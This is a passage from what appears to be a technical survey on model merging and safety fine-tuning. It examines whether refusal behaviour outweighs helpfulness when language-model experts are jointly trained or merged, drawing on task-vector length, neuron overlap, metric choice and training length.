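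A sweep like this could test the 2022 claim directly. If harmlessness is easier to learn, a 10% share of harmlessness data should bring a model closer to its best harmlessness accuracy than a 10% share of helpfulness data brings it to its best helpfulness accuracy. Bai and colleagues instead used the sweep to argue that the two objectives conflict and that the conflict is milder in larger models. The models in the sweep also only rank existing responses, so it can't show whether a refusal is easier to write than a helpful answer.

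### Three meanings of "easy"

Refusing could be easy because a model needs few training updates to learn it, because a refusal is short and fixed, or because the usual metric reaches its maximum early. Each explanation predicts a different result for a merge.

Some evidence suggests that a little training is enough to teach a model to refuse. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) added safety examples to ordinary instruction data and compared models trained with different numbers of them, including none, 500 and 2,000. A limited number made the models safer without harming their general abilities, while too many made them treat harmless requests as dangerous.

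In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used a single example to make chat models refuse malicious requests more often, after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, summarizing dialogues, had made them less safe. That fine-tuning had raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with malicious requests from 1.5% to 30.9%. After ten epochs of training on one question about bypassing security checks, paired with a one-line refusal, its compliance fell to zero and its summarization score did not change. The same training lowered compliance from 45.2% to 18.5% in Mistral-7B and from 33.9% to 10.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. But all of these models had learned to refuse before, and relearning to refuse may take much less training than learning it the first time.

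If refusing takes few updates to learn, the harmless expert should have a small task vector. It should then have less influence on the merged model, because averaging and TIES both favour larger changes. Helpfulness should therefore dominate, yet the claim that refusing is easier to learn is supposed to explain why harmlessness does.

One possibility is that training continues long after the model has learned to refuse, so the harmless expert could still finish with a large task vector. Over-optimisation would then explain why the harmless expert dominates, and the ease of learning to refuse would explain only why over-optimisation starts so early.

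The other is that a small change can have a large effect if it falls on sensitive weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They identified the main directions in which safety training had moved a model's weights, then fine-tuned the model on maths problems and kept only the part of the new change that lay in those directions. This improved maths accuracy more than keeping an equal amount of change in random directions. Safety training therefore seems to move weights that affect behaviour unusually strongly, so a short harmless vector could still have a large effect. But because the test used maths, which has nothing to do with safety, a helpful expert could benefit from these directions too.

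Studies of how compactly models represent refusal don't settle the question either. *LSSF* (2026) treats the safety part of a weight change as concentrated in a few directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction is not enough to describe refusal, and *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that over-refusal takes more dimensions to describe than refusal of harmful requests.

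Refusals are also short and vary little. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared models' responses to harmful prompts before and after safety training, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Most of the difference was in the first few tokens. Once a response opens with "I cannot fulfill your request", even a model without safety training tends to continue in a way that looks safe.

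If refusing takes fewer steps than helping, refusals should survive damage that ruins longer answers. Suppose merging makes each step of a response go wrong 1% of the time, and the model never recovers from a mistake. A refusal that depends on one step still works 99% of the time, while an explanation with 50 steps works only 61% of the time. However, if the helpful expert makes the merged model likely to open with "Sure", the model is likely to lose the whole refusal. Because a refusal depends on so few steps, merging could shift the model abruptly towards either objective.

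Recognising a harmful request and refusing it are also separate steps. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represent the two at different positions in the prompt, and that one can occur without the other. A merged model could recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. It could also keep the harmless expert's refusals but lose subtler things the expert had learned. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that finding refusal in a few components doesn't show that safety as a whole is just an added filter.

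Finally, measuring harmlessness by refusal rate may make it look easy, because a merged model can lose part of what the harmless expert learned and still get full marks for refusing. Harmlessness would then seem to dominate, but its lead should shrink on tests that also reward a good reply. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, ensures that the response labelled more harmless does not sacrifice helpfulness. Even so, among the reward models that were strong overall, those that did well on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness, and vice versa. So tests that give full marks to a stock refusal don't fully explain the conflict between the two objectives.

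### What a mixed reward model keeps

Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness give some evidence of which objective prevails when a single model learns both. Tanwar and Atanasova fine-tuned six small language models as reward models, three from the SmolLM2 family and three from the GPT-2 family, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. They trained separate versions of each model on Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, and both combined, using three random seeds for each version, which gave 54 reward models.

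They then measured *behavioural retention*. Let C be the set of test items that a model ranks correctly. Retention is

|C_mixed ∩ (C_helpful ∪ C_harmless)| / |C_helpful ∪ C_harmless|.

Retention measures how many items the mixed model got right out of those that at least one of the two single-objective models got right. Unlike share kept, it doesn't subtract what an untrained model would score. It also doesn't show which of the two models the mixed one resembles more, so the table below gives the accuracy of all three.

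| Test | Correct choice | Helpful only | Harmless only | Mixed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Hard | better answer | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% | 0.96 |
| LLMBar neighbour | better answer | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% | 0.24 |
| Offensive requests | refusal | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% | 0.87 |
| Dangerous requests | refusal | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% | 0.43 |
| Do Not Answer | refusal | 11.2% | 88.7% | 31.2% | 0.33 |
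| XSTest, unsafe prompts | refusal | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% | 0.86 |
| XSTest, safe prompts | answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% | 0.68 |

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that coarse behaviours survive joint training while finer ones degrade. The mixed models retained nearly all of their performance on AlpacaEval Hard, which tests general instruction following. They retained little on the LLMBar neighbour test, which uses closely similar instructions to detect models that wrongly prefer a superficially good answer.

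This distinction works less well for refusals. Do Not Answer and the set of dangerous requests both test whether a model prefers to refuse requests it clearly should refuse, which seems no subtler than refusing an offensive request. Yet retention on these two sets is less than half as high.

The low figures may have a simpler explanation. On most of these tests, the helpful and harmless models make opposite choices, so one of them is right on nearly every item. This makes retention close to the mixed model's ordinary accuracy, as the table shows. A retention of 0.24 on LLMBar neighbour mostly means that the mixed model made the same choices as the helpful model, which is usually wrong on that test.

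The mixed model resembles the helpful one on most tests. On all 17 helpfulness tests, its average accuracy is closer to the helpful model's than to the harmless model's. Tanwar and Atanasova also calculated its overlap with each single-objective model, and the overlap with the helpful model was larger on all 17. On the eight harmlessness tests, the mixed model's accuracy is closer to the helpful model's on five and to the harmless model's on the other three, which all call for a refusal.

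We can also estimate the share of each gain that the mixed model keeps by assuming that an untrained reward model would be right half the time. The mixed model keeps 97% of the helpful model's gain on AlpacaEval Hard and 74% of the harmless model's gain on XSTest's unsafe prompts. On Do Not Answer, the share is −49% because the mixed model scores below chance. If refusing were so easy to learn that it crowded out everything else, the effect should have been clearest on these refusal tests.

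The XSTest results also show that the mixed model learned more than a general preference for refusing. It preferred an answer for most safe prompts and a refusal for most unsafe ones.

However, most of the training data concerned helpfulness. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Tanwar and Atanasova list 161,000 training examples, nearly the whole collection, and mention no rebalancing, so their mixed models probably saw about 2.7 times as many helpfulness examples as harmlessness examples. Small models were also the most sensitive to the mixture in Bai and colleagues' sweep. The results are evidence against the idea that harmlessness prevails even when it makes up only about a quarter of the data, but they don't show that helpfulness would prevail with equal amounts.

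Model size also mattered. In the SmolLM2 family, validation accuracy was about one point lower for the largest mixed model than for the single-objective models, and about six points lower for the smallest. The largest mixed model preferred to refuse 69% of the dangerous requests, compared with 15% for the smallest. The pattern was less regular in the GPT-2 family, where the largest mixed model did worse than the middle one.

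One result hints that harmlessness takes fewer examples to learn than helpfulness. On validation data for their own objective, the helpful-only models averaged 71.2% accuracy and the harmless-only models 71.8%. If Tanwar and Atanasova used each dataset whole, the harmless-only models matched the helpful-only ones with well under half as many comparisons. This is weak evidence, because the labels may be more consistent in one dataset than in the other.

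### Neurons that serve both objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova also searched the reward models for the neurons (individual units in a layer) that each objective depends on. For each objective, they took the 10% of neurons most active on its own data and set their output to zero (*ablation*). The harmless model then lost 12 to 13 points on the harmlessness tests and gained slightly on the helpfulness tests. The helpful model lost 7 points on the helpfulness tests and gained 5 on the harmlessness tests. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that these neurons support their own objective and inhibit the other.

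The second part of that conclusion is doubtful, because ablation may simply have made the models worse at telling responses apart. Seventeen of Tanwar and Atanasova's tests ask a model to choose between two responses, so guessing would score 50%. Ablation moved 33 of the 34 results for the helpful and harmless models on these tests closer to 50%. On XSTest, for example, the harmless model's accuracy fell by 27 points on unsafe prompts and rose by 27 points on safe ones. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that ablation made the models' scores bunch closer to zero, which fits this explanation too.

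Their results on shared neurons are more informative. By their measure, the neurons used by the helpful and harmless models overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random from the same layers. Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its harmlessness score by 10 points and its helpfulness score by 4.4. Ablating neurons used for only one objective lowered either score by at most 1.2 points.

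Tanwar and Atanasova ran a *patching* experiment to test whether the objectives use the shared neurons in compatible ways. They copied these neurons' activity from the helpful model into the mixed model, did the same with the harmless model, and checked whether the two copies changed the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction. Scores range from −1 (never) to +1 (always). On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons scored −0.5, while random neurons scored +0.375. On helpfulness tests, the shared neurons scored −0.039, which shows no consistent agreement or disagreement. The objectives therefore seem to compete for the same neurons on harmlessness tests, but there is little sign of this on helpfulness tests.

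*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found something similar in language models trained with DPO. Patching the shared neurons of a safety-trained model with activity from a helpful model made it more helpful but less safe, and patching in the other direction had the opposite effect.

The sizes of these effects give a rough idea of which objective can be added with less loss of the other. In the first pair of models, the safety patch lowered helpfulness by 3.5 points, compared with the 9.3 points that the helpful patch had added. The helpful patch lowered safety by 9.7 points, compared with the 12.9 that the safety patch had added. Adding safety therefore caused the smaller proportional loss. The second pair had the same pattern, but the third reversed it. The safety patch lowered helpfulness by 2.9 points, more than the 2.1 that the helpful patch had added, while the helpful patch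 lowered safety by 2.8 points, compared with the 8.3 that the safety patch had added. Two cases out of three are not enough to conclude that safety is generally easier to express.

### From joint training to merging

Bai and colleagues, like Tanwar and Atanasova, trained one model on both objectives together instead of merging separate models. Joint training includes both harmful and ordinary requests, so the model can learn to resolve the conflict by treating them differently. Two experts trained separately don't have that opportunity, and averaging their weights adds no new examples. A merged model could therefore be more lopsided than a jointly trained one, toward either helpfulness or harmlessness.

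The amount of data also affects joint training and merging differently. In joint training, adding helpfulness examples directly pushes the model towards helpfulness. In a merge, extra examples affect the result only by changing the helpful expert, for instance if longer training makes its task vector larger, and the developer sets the merge weight separately. The 73% share of helpfulness data may explain why the mixed reward models resembled the helpful ones, but it doesn't predict which objective would dominate an equal merge.

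The overlap between neurons probably carries over to merging, because Tanwar and Atanasova measured it in models trained separately from the same starting point. If both experts have changed the weights around the same neurons in incompatible ways, averaging will give weights between the two. Which behaviour survives would then depend on how large each change is and how sensitive the model is to it.

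Tanwar and Atanasova's models could also provide a direct test. Each of the six language models has a helpful and a harmless version for each of three seeds, making 18 pairs. If both versions in a pair began with the same scoring layer, a researcher could average their weights and run the same tests on the merged model. If the merged models refused far more often than the jointly trained ones, that would suggest harmlessness has an advantage in merging that it lacks in joint training.

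## Refusal merged with harm grading: does the larger weight change prevail?

If the larger task vector tends to prevail in a merge, the dominant objective will usually be the one whose expert moved further from the base model. A developer can make a task vector larger just by training for longer or at a higher learning rate, so harmlessness could dominate even if refusing were no easier to learn, write or score than helping. The most direct evidence for this explanation comes from Choudhary and colleagues, who merged a model trained to refuse harmful requests with one trained to grade how harmful a request is.

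Both objectives concern safety, so the experiment is only a proxy for merging a helpful model with a harmless one. The proxy is reasonable in some ways, because the grading expert almost never refuses and a correct grade, like a helpful answer, depends on the content of the prompt. But grading is a narrow classification task, and a merge that ruins it might do much less damage to ordinary conversation.

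### Four merges of one pair

Choudhary and colleagues fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-following model from Google. They trained one copy, the refusal expert, on WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 examples for teaching models to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get around safety training. They trained the other, the grading expert, on about 9,000 examples from CARES, a set of medical prompts labelled by harmfulness from level 0 to level 3. Some CARES prompts hide the harmful request behind indirect wording or role-play.

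Both experts had the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. The refusal expert had many more examples, so it went through up to 49,000 updates, compared with up to 1,700 for the grading expert. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss from each run, which may have come before the final update.

They then merged the two experts at equal weights with linear averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES (DARE followed by TIES).

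| Model | Harm grades correct | Jailbreaks refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading expert | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal expert | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The linear merge kept (81.1 − 28.7)/(88.0 − 28.7) = 88% of the refusal gain and (12.7 − 0.3)/(77.0 − 0.3) = 16% of the grading gain. TIES kept 90% and 0.4%, respectively. By this measure, refusal prevails in every merge.

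The refusal result is more surprising because the grading expert refused only 0.8% of jailbreaks, far fewer than the base model. If scores changed linearly between the two experts, an equal merge would score 44% on refusal and 39% on grading. The linear merge scored far above these values on refusal and far below them on grading, so the hypothesis behind rewarded soups fails here for grading.

The merged models also inherited much of the refusal expert's over-refusal. The base model declined 7.1% of benign prompts and the refusal expert 26.2%. The linear merge declined 19.0%, so its increase over the base model was 62% of the expert's. The TIES merge refused only 1.1 points more jailbreaks than the linear merge, but 6.7 points more benign prompts. Linear merging therefore balanced the two kinds of refusal better, and it also produced better harm grades.

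### How a longer task vector could prevail

Choudhary and colleagues explain the imbalance by the size of the two task vectors. In every transformer layer, the refusal expert's task vector was four to five times as long as the grading expert's (0.84 to 1.41 against 0.20 to 0.35). The two vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of only 0.011, so they did not point in opposite directions overall, which would have been the obvious alternative explanation.

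Size matters in TIES because the sign election favours the larger change. Refusal won 73.5% of the conflicts, whereas a vector 4.5 times as long would win about 86% if both sets of changes followed bell curves centred on zero. Part of refusal's extra length probably comes from a small number of very large changes. Where refusal wins a conflict, TIES applies refusal's change in full instead of halving it, which may be why TIES preserved refusal slightly better than averaging did.

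Linear merging has no election. It halves both task vectors and adds them, so half of the grading expert's change is always there, however large the refusal expert's change is. The quadratic example used earlier for rewarded soups, in which a score falls equally fast in all directions from its own expert, shows how length could matter anyway. For perpendicular task vectors of lengths a and b, the objective whose vector has length a keeps

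1 − (1 + b²/a²)/4

of its gain at the midpoint. Inside the brackets, the 1 is the cost of halving the objective's own task vector, and b²/a² is the cost of adding half of the other one. If one vector is 4.5 times as long as the other, its objective keeps 74%, and the other objective ends up at −431%, far worse than the base model. An objective falls below the base model once the other vector is more than about 1.7 times as long as its own.

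The example correctly predicts which objective prevails, but its numbers are wrong. Refusal kept 88%, although the formula allows at most 75% for perpendicular vectors. Grading ended up somewhat above the base model, although the example predicted it would be far below. The weakest assumption is probably that a score falls equally fast in all directions, because a network can usually change a lot in some directions with little effect on a given task.

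If grading is instead less sensitive to movement along the refusal vector than along its own vector, the second term is multiplied by a factor s between 0 and 1, and the observed 16% would correspond to an s of about 0.12. If s were zero, the refusal vector could be any length without harming grading. The effect on grading therefore depends on both length and sensitivity, and Choudhary and colleagues measured only length.

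The outcome also depends on how much of each task vector is added. In the quadratic example, adding both in full, as task arithmetic can, would keep 95% of the longer vector's gain but push the shorter vector's objective down to −1,925% of its gain. Experiments with randomly chosen language models suggest that averaging offers some protection. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that averages of nearly perpendicular task vectors stayed close to the base model and performed stably. When the vectors were added without dividing by the total weight, accuracy fell quickly as the scaling factor increased.

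### A rerun with equal amounts of data

The refusal expert had about 29 times as much training data as the grading expert, so the result might depend on the data rather than the size of the weight changes. To check this, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal expert on 9,000 WildJailbreak examples, the same number the grading expert had, and repeated all the merges.

| Model | Harm grades correct | Jailbreaks refused | Benign prompts answered |
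|---|---|---|---|
| Grading expert | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal expert, 9,000 examples | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
| Linear | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| SLERP | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| DARE-TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

The smaller dataset reduced the share of weights that moved by more than 0.002 from 0.10% to 0.002%. Choudhary and colleagues don't give the layer-by-layer vector lengths for this run, so the new refusal vector could still be about as long as the grading vector, or longer.

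If a long refusal vector had been suppressing correct grading, shrinking it should have raised the share of correct grades. With linear merging, that share instead fell from 12.7% to 10.5%. With TIES it stayed near zero, while refusal kept 84% of its gain. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that the sign election may amplify even a small difference in size. This is possible, but it makes the explanation hard to refute unless someone measures the difference.

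DARE-TIES reversed the balance, keeping 26% of the grading gain and 1% of the refusal gain. The merged model performs almost the same as the base model on jailbreaks and benign prompts. Choudhary and colleagues think random deletion removed enough of the smaller refusal changes for the grading changes to survive.

The DARE-TIES results partly fit the size explanation. DARE-TIES preserved more refusal than any other method with the full data, and the least with the smaller refusal changes. But TIES still favoured refusal with the same smaller changes. Random deletion should make a merge more even, but it doesn't obviously explain why grading would prevail. Repeating the merge a few times with different random deletions would show whether the reversal is stable.

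Choudhary and colleagues interpret the matched run as causal support for the role of the size of the weight change, but they note that the new refusal expert was also worse at refusing. It refused 77.0% of jailbreaks, down from 88.0%, and refused more benign prompts. The reversal under DARE-TIES supports their interpretation, but the linear and TIES results give it little support because grading didn't improve under either method.

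A simpler control would be to average the grading expert with the *base model* instead of the refusal expert, which halves the grading vector and adds nothing else. If about 12% of the resulting model's grades are correct, then the linear merge lost grading ability because the grading vector was halved, and the refusal vector did little further harm. If 60% are correct, the refusal vector caused the loss.

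### How much of the gap comes from the metric

Grading starts at 0.3% and has to reach 77.0%, while refusal starts at 28.7%. If each percentage reflects an underlying tendency that training moves steadily, it will rise slowly near zero and much faster in the middle of the range. Half of the change in that tendency can then produce most of the gain in refusal but very little of the gain in grading.

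A common way to correct for this is to use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. On a log-odds scale, a merge halfway between the base model and each expert would get 9% of the grades right and refuse 63% of the jailbreaks. In ordinary percentages, refusal would seem to dominate, even though each objective had kept half of its gain in log-odds.

Choudhary and colleagues don't use this scale, but the shares can be recalculated from their percentages.

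| Merge | Refusal, percentages | Grading, percentages | Refusal, log-odds | Grading, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, full data | 88% | 16% | 82% | 55% |
| TIES, full data | 90% | 0.4% | 84% | 10% |
| DARE-TIES, full data | 95% | 0.7% | 92% | 14% |
| Linear, matched data | 62% | 13% | 60% | 52% |
| TIES, matched data | 84% | 0.1% | 81% | 4% |
| DARE-TIES, matched data | 1% | 26% | 1% | 63% |

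Much of the asymmetry in the linear merges may therefore come from the metric. With the full data, the gap between refusal and grading shrinks from 72 percentage points to 27. With matched data, the linear merge looks nearly even. With TIES, however, refusal dominates on both scales and in both runs.

Log-odds also improve the fit between the quadratic example and the results for refusal. As the ratio of lengths falls from 4.5 to 1, the example predicts that refusal's share will drop from 74% to 50%, and the observed share dropped from 82% to 60%. The example also predicts a large recovery for grading, but grading's share barely changed. Size could explain why refusal did so well in the first linear merge, but not why grading did so badly.

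These recalculated shares depend heavily on the base model's score of 0.3%, which is three correct grades per thousand prompts. If the base model had scored 0.1%, the full-data linear merge would keep 61% of the grading gain, and at 1% it would keep 46%. If the starting point were instead 25%, the score from guessing among four equally common levels, the merge would be worse than the starting point on either scale. Log-odds also treat all the prompts as equally difficult, which they surely aren't.

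### Lost recognition or a lost label?

The base model gets 0.3% of four-way choices right, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, most likely because it rarely gives a grade in the expected form. It may instead discuss the medical question, add a warning or refuse, none of which would count as a correct grade. Fine-tuning on CARES taught the grading expert both to judge harm and to produce structured output, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate the two skills.

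The same problem affects the merged models. Choudhary and colleagues describe the outcome as refusal overwriting recognition, but a model can recognise how harmful a request is and still fail to print the label. A score of 12.7% could come from a model that grades one response in six and is as accurate as the expert when it does. It could also come from a model that gives a grade half of the time and guesses. Only the second model would have lost the expert's ability to judge harm.

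Refusals make this more of a concern. A model can't easily refuse a prompt and grade it in the same reply, so a merged model that refuses most harmful CARES prompts will lose marks on every one it refuses, even if it recognised the harm. In the WildJailbreak tests, grading may instead interfere with refusing. The grading expert refused almost no jailbreaks and no benign prompts, perhaps because it answered many of them with a grade. If so, its 100% score on benign prompts would be weak evidence of helpfulness.

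To test whether the merged model can still grade harm, researchers could count how many replies contain a valid grade and report the accuracy of those alone. They could also compare the probabilities that the model gives to the four labels, without letting it write anything else. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 study, found that models represent the two at different positions in the prompt. This suggests a third test, looking for the harm level in the model's internal activity. If the level is still there, a small amount of training on the output format might bring the grades back.

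This also bears on the three senses in which refusing might be "easy". A grade from 0 to 3 is at least as short as a refusal, so being short doesn't guarantee that a reply survives a merge. However, a grade has to appear in an exact form to count, whereas a model can refuse in many wordings.

### What the attention heads show

Choudhary and colleagues also tried to locate the damage inside the network. Gemma-3-1B-IT has 104 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. For each model, they searched for the smallest set of heads that would keep performance within 3% of its original level. They switched off the other heads by replacing each one's output with its average over 128 prompts.

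The grading expert needed 76 heads and the refusal expert 63, with 46 in common. That leaves 30 heads that only the grading expert needed, 17 that only the refusal expert needed and 11 that neither needed. The next table gives the share of each group that the merged models still needed in the full-data run.

| Heads needed by | Linear | SLERP | TIES | DARE-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading expert only (30) | 43% | 67% | 43% | 60% |
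| Refusal expert only (17) | 82% | 71% | 76% | 29% |
| Both experts (46) | 63% | 63% | 52% | 63% |
| Neither expert (11) | 73% | 45% | 36% | 73% |

In the linear and TIES merges, refusal's heads survived at nearly twice the rate of grading's, as the size explanation would suggest. With matched data, this difference mostly disappeared. Choudhary and colleagues say both findings support their explanation.

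However, the method seems too noisy to support much. The linear and SLERP merges are practically the same model, yet the linear merge needed 13 of the grading expert's 30 heads and the SLERP merge needed 20. The search evidently finds one of many adequate sets of heads, and Choudhary and colleagues warn against treating the exact positions as definitive. The linear merge also needed 8 of the 11 heads that neither expert needed, a larger share than it needed of the heads that both experts needed.

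The number of surviving heads doesn't predict which behaviour survives either. DARE-TIES kept only 5 of refusal's 17 heads but had the highest refusal rate of the four. It kept 18 of grading's 30 heads but got only 0.8% of the grades right. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that a head can remain necessary even though its merged weights no longer perform their original function. That seems right, so counting heads can't show which objective a merge has preserved.

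### Other merges with unequal task vectors

These results come from one pair of experts, one model with a billion parameters and one merge weight. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge these limits and name the experiment that would best test their explanation, which is to rescale the two task vectors to the same length before merging.

For linear merging, changing the merge weight has almost the same effect. If the refusal vector is 4.5 times as long as the grading vector, giving the grading expert 82% of the weight makes the two contributions equal in length. In the quadratic example, each objective then keeps 30% of its gain. A sweep over merge weights would show whether the real models come close to this balance.

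Experiments on image classification give some idea of what to expect. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an image classifier separately on eight tasks. They then retrained one of the eight resulting models at a time with a learning rate ten times higher, which made its task vector five to seven times as long, and merged that model with the original models for the other seven tasks.

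Every method tested did worse on this classifier. Averaged over the eight tasks, the share of the experts' gains over the base model that task arithmetic kept fell from 54% to 39% when one vector was long, and the share TIES kept fell from 63% to 28%. TIES lost 14.9 points of average accuracy, and the task with the long vector could account for at most 9.3 of these, even if its accuracy fell to zero. The tasks with short vectors must therefore have lost accuracy, as the size explanation predicts. TIES also lost more than task arithmetic, which fits its poor results with harm grading.

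The same thing happened in a merge of Llama2-7B language models, each an expert on one of four text-classification tasks. One long vector lowered the average score under task arithmetic from 75.9 to 55.3. Unequal lengths therefore do damage in language models too, but the averages don't show how the score changed on each task.

Yoshida and colleagues give a geometric explanation. Suppose two perpendicular vectors are added, and the shorter is δ times the length of the longer. The cosine between the sum and the longer vector is 1/√(1 + δ²), and the cosine between the sum and the shorter vector is δ/√(1 + δ²). When the longer vector is 4.5 times the length of the shorter, the cosines are 0.98 and 0.22, so the merged change points in almost the same direction as the longer vector. They infer that the merged model will behave like the expert with the longer vector.

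A larger weight change does not necessarily prevail in a merge. If a model's output responds roughly linearly to small changes in its weights, the smaller change has about the same effect on its own task whether or not the larger one is added. The larger change does harm only if it also alters the outputs on that task, which depends on how sensitive those outputs are to it. A small cosine similarity between the two changes does not by itself show that those outputs are unaffected.

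A rescaling experiment by Yoshida and colleagues is a further reason for caution. When they shrank the longest vector to the average length of the others, the merged models improved only slightly. The models recovered only after the researchers also briefly trained the shrunken expert to imitate its original outputs, which brought task arithmetic's average accuracy back to 70.0%, against 70.4% before the mismatch. They explain that shrinking an expert makes it worse at its own task and that the extra training repairs this. But the training could also change the vector's direction, so length may be only part of the problem.

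*Task Alignment*, a second vision study by de Jorge, de Souza and colleagues (2026), found even less benefit from making task vectors equal in length. The four tasks included depth estimation and recovering the shape of human bodies. Their vectors differed widely in length, so the average pointed mostly towards the longest ones. Shrinking them all to the length of the shortest, layer by layer, raised overall performance from 0.877 to 0.878, where 1 means matching the separate experts.

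This doesn't rule out the size explanation, because a single overall score can stay the same while one task gains and another loses. After every merge, De Jorge and colleagues also retrained the part of the model that produces each task's final output, which can repair some of the damage. Still, the two studies give developers less reason to expect that making the weight changes equal in length will fix a merge.

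Yoshida and colleagues found that a merge can depend on how confident the experts are, as well as on the size of their weight changes. They made some experts less confident by treating each correct label as slightly uncertain during training. Merging these experts lowered task arithmetic's average accuracy on the images from 70.4% to 51.0%, a bigger drop than weight changes of unequal length caused. The effect was much weaker and less consistent in language models. If the refusal expert was very confident and the grading expert often split its probability between neighbouring levels, refusal might survive better for that reason. Choudhary and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so their results can't rule this out.

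### Training length

The refusal expert also trained for much longer than the grading expert, and longer training changes more than the length of a task vector. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, trained image and text experts for between 2 and 2,048 steps and merged experts trained for the same number of steps. With full fine-tuning, most merging methods did best with experts trained for about 256 steps, even though the experts themselves kept improving after that. For the text model T5-Base, TIES lost 4.5 points of accuracy between 256 and 2,048 steps. Plain averaging was the exception and did not get worse with longer training.

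Horoi and colleagues trace the loss to difficult examples. Late in training, the experts were mostly memorising unusual cases, and sign conflicts between the task vectors increased. In the image merges, more than half of the training examples that an expert had classified correctly but the merged model got wrong were among the hardest 30%. If that holds for language models, merging may destroy fine distinctions between levels of harm first, even when the task vectors are equally long. This could help to explain why matching the amount of data didn't restore the harm grading.

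Unequal training time doesn't necessarily make a merge worse, though. Horoi and colleagues stopped training each text expert once its validation accuracy levelled off, so the number of steps varied widely between tasks. Merging these experts with task arithmetic reached 75.0%, compared with 73.7% when all experts trained for the same number of steps, even at the best common stopping point.

A more recent study, *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026), reached partly opposite results. The researchers merged five experts built on Qwen 3.5 models, covering maths, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety. They trained each expert for between a quarter and five times as long as it needed to reach its best validation result. On the four tasks other than safety, plain averaging got worse with longer training and TIES got better. The researchers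 point out that they used larger models, a constant learning rate and LoRA adapters of higher rank, which can change the weights in more ways. Horoi and colleagues, who also tested LoRA adapters, had found that long training did less damage at higher ranks.

Refusal depended strongly on the merging method. The table gives these refusal rates for the largest model (4 billion parameters) on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

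| Merging method | Best validation point | Three times as long | Five times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 25.5% | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 42.0% | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| TIES | 53.5% | 68.5% | 64.0% |
| DARE-TIES | 53.5% | 60.0% | 61.5% |

Refusal survived averaging for Choudhary and colleagues, but it doesn't always. Averaging five experts keeps only a fifth of the safety expert's weight change, compared with half when merging two, and TIES restores much of the lost strength. This may explain the gap between averaging and TIES, even if refusal has no special advantage. Kozodoi and colleagues think instead that refusal training changes a small, localised set of weights, which TIES preserves. Longer training didn't help every model. In the 2-billion-parameter model, refusal under TIES fell from 36.0% at the best validation point to 16.5% after training three times as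 long.

Both studies mostly lengthened training for all the experts together, so they can't show what happens when one objective gets more training than the other. The training method may create even larger gaps in the size of the weight changes. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports a roughly 30-fold difference in size between task vectors from supervised fine-tuning and those from reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. TIES and DARE gave unreliable merges there too.

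Anthropic's 2022 collection has about 2.7 times as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness comparisons. A developer who trained one expert on each part, with the same settings and number of passes, would probably get a longer task vector for the helpful expert. If the size explanation is right, helpfulness should then dominate an equal merge, especially under TIES, contrary to the usual worry that merges are over-cautious. If harmlessness dominated anyway, task vector size could not be the main reason.

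## Merging helpful, honest and harmless models: what the safety scores count

A merged model can score higher on safety mostly because it has become more willing to answer, which makes harmlessness seem to prevail. This happened in a broad comparison by Yang and colleagues, who merged models trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On Llama-3, one merge raised the harmlessness score by 33% and the helpfulness score by less than 1%. But the harmlessness score is the average of two tests, one of which gives models a higher score for answering.

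### Five experts and twelve merging methods

Yang and colleagues started from two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They sorted ten preference datasets by what the annotators had judged, then used DPO to train one expert on each group. Three experts each learned one objective (helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness). A fourth learned from data on both helpfulness and honesty, and a fifth from data on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of the labels came from GPT-4 rather than people.

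Yang and colleagues merged the five experts with a new method, RESM, and with twelve existing ones, including averaging, TIES and DARE. For comparison, they trained single models on mixtures of all the data, chosen by a fixed ratio, by a reward model's scores, or with Hummer, which measures how much preference datasets conflict. They report that RESM gains 2% to 5% over data mixing and 1% to 3% over other merging methods.

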